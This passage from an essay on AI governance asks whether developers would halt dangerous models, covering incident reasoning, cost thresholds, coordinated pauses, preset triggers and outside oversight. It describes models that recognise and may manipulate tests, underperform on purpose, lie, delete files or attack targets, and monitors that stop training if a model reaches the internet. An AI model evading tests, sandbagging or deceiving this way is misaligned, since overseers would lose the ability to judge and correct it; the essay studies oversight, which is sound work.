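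A developer that judges incidents one at a time can greatly underestimate the risk from a model. Suppose that staff think there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a certain kind of incident is three times as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one. One incident should raise their estimate to about 3%, which many people would dismiss. Four independent incidents should raise it to about 45%, but staff who explain away each incident and return to 1% will never reach that estimate.

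However, the four incidents may not be independent. If they all happened in hacking tests with the same badly designed scorer, they might be little more informative than one. A developer that makes this argument could be reasoning well or making excuses, and would need a different kind of test to find out which.

### The case that they would stop

The people who run AI companies say they are afraid of what they are building. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic," and Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build it than let humanity lose control of its future. OpenAI gives up little by making these statements, and they may help it win rules that also slow its competitors. The September pause is better evidence because it required a sacrifice.

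Even sincere fear of catastrophe will lead a developer to stop a model only if the developer thinks that particular model is dangerous. NASA's managers were afraid of losing a crew, but most thought the seals would hold. An AI executive could likewise fear superintelligence but believe that this year's model is safe.

Employees may be more willing to stop, and they see evidence that outsiders don't. Siddiqui reports that, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Altman used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals. Constantin mentions a July 2026 appeal involving 1,134 staff from OpenAI and other AI companies. Researchers are hard to replace, so a company has reason to listen to them. But when worried employees resign, the people left to judge the next warning are less worried on average. Staff will also have less influence as AI takes over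 more of the research, because the company will need them less.

Developers also have legal reasons for caution, including California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Regulators in California and the European Union have begun to set requirements for advanced AI, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet them. A company may have more to fear from breaking a rule it has described to a regulator than from rewriting a voluntary policy.

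Companies also lose customers if their models lie or delete files. This is probably the most dependable reason to stop a bad model, since it doesn't require a company to care about humanity, and it may have contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. But it applies only to faults that customers notice. A model that would sabotage a laboratory under rare conditions might still sell extremely well if it was pleasant and accurate for millions of people.

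### Who pays for stopping, and who pays for a catastrophe

A company can act rationally, take every warning seriously and still run far too much risk. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its developer $10 billion and that the catastrophe it might cause would cost the world $10 trillion. If the developer had to bear both costs, the threshold rule would tell it to stop once the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 0.1%:

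10 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

But a company can't lose more money than it is worth. If this one is worth $1 trillion, then its own threshold is about 1%:

10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

At a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the company would do better to continue than to stop the model. Its own expected loss would be $5 billion, less than the nearly $10 billion it would save, but the expected loss to the world would be $50 billion.

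Higher stakes would not change the company's decision. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the probability of catastrophe at which stopping the model is worthwhile would fall to about 0.01% for the world as a whole, but it would stay at 1% for the company, which can't lose more than it is worth. The same limit applies to lawsuits, since a court can't collect $10 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion.

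Rivals can raise the threshold further. Let F be the cost of stopping, L the developer's own loss in a catastrophe and r the share of the danger that stopping would remove. The developer should then stop when

p > F / (F + rL).

If other companies are building equally dangerous models that could cause the same harm, and stopping would remove only a fifth of the danger, the company's threshold for stopping rises from 1% to about 5%. If the danger comes from a defect in one company's model, stopping that model removes all of it, so what rivals are doing doesn't justify a higher threshold.

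A coordinated pause would remove more of the danger than one company stopping alone. It would also cost the company less, because customers couldn't leave for a competitor. If the pause removed all of the danger and reduced the cost of stopping from $10 billion to $1 billion, the company's threshold for stopping would fall to about 0.1%.

The calculation includes only money. The worst catastrophes would also kill the company's leaders and their families, and leaders who kept that in mind might stop the model at a much lower probability of catastrophe. They might also stop it because they cared about everyone else. But the board, investors and staff would have to go along with the decision, and most of them would be weighing a certain loss this quarter against a disaster that probably wouldn't happen.

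### Tests that a model can recognize

Applying any of these thresholds requires estimating the chance of catastrophe, which is harder when a model can tell that it is being tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, the early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of a test in 96% of cases.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that did believe it might still behave normally. The older Mythos 5, for example, attacked no less often after the institute told it that its target was a real person. So a model's belief that it is in a test doesn't always explain its behavior. The belief could even make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real.

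But if the model raises the possibility of a test 96% of the time, investigators would have only about 40 tests in every 1,000 where it didn't. Suppose it would do something dangerous in 2% of the situations it took to be real. Even if it took all 40 of those tests to be real, there would be about a 45% chance that investigators saw nothing wrong in them. Investigators also know about the model's suspicions only because it writes out its reasoning, and a model could suspect a test without writing that down.

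Anthropic writes in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing," and that the company can't guarantee it will keep meeting its own recommendations on misaligned models. OpenAI's framework covers models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. If OpenAI can't get a model to show its full ability, it plans to assume a cautious upper limit. This is sensible for abilities but hard to do for intentions. The most cautious assumption about a model's intentions is that it would cause a disaster if it could, and a company that assumed this about every model could hardly release any.

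If tests become less informative, people will rely more on what they already believed. Optimists will take a clean result as grounds to release the model, while pessimists will suspect that it behaved well because it was being tested. The decision will then depend heavily on which side has the burden of proof.

### Arrangements that would make stopping more likely

Each of the pessimists' reasons calls for a different remedy.

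| Why a developer might continue | What could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is ambiguous | A rule that work stops unless someone shows it is safe | The company may accept its own weak argument |
| Delay is costly | An outside body with the power to halt a model | It may depend on the company for information |
| Rivals carry on | A coordinated pause or a law that covers them all | Antitrust law, and developers in other countries |
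| Each incident has an excuse | Preset triggers, and a shared record of incidents | Nobody can write a trigger for a danger they haven't imagined |

Preset triggers let people decide in advance when to stop a model, while they are calm and no launch is at stake. OpenAI now has a very strict one. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

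An automatic stop suits a training run, because a false alarm wastes only some time and computing power. A false alarm that cut off a model used by millions of people would be far more expensive, so a company would probably set the trigger for an automatic stop much higher or leave the decision to an executive. The company could also rewrite the trigger later, as Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment. A trigger is more credible if changing it requires the consent of someone who doesn't profit from the model.

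OpenAI has also proposed to shift the burden of proof. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is working towards a full safety case. The proposal resembles the Navy's SUBSAFE program, but the managers who have to deliver a submarine on time can't relax SUBSAFE's requirements, whereas under OpenAI's 2025 framework the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on safety. OpenAI's safety advisers can make recommendations but have no veto.

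An outside authority could have that veto. A regulator loses no revenue when a model goes off sale, so it could act at the example's 0.1% threshold instead of the company's 1%. It might also stop too many harmless models, because officials would take the blame for a disaster but little blame for a useful product that never appeared. And one country's regulator can't stop developers elsewhere, which is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorsed government action, combined with agreements among companies, to help pace AI development.

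Auditors without a veto could still make incidents harder to explain away. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so each auditor may see only a few odd events with plausible excuses. The single auditor in Alaga and Schuett's proposal would see the incidents at all the companies and could notice if the same excuse recurred.
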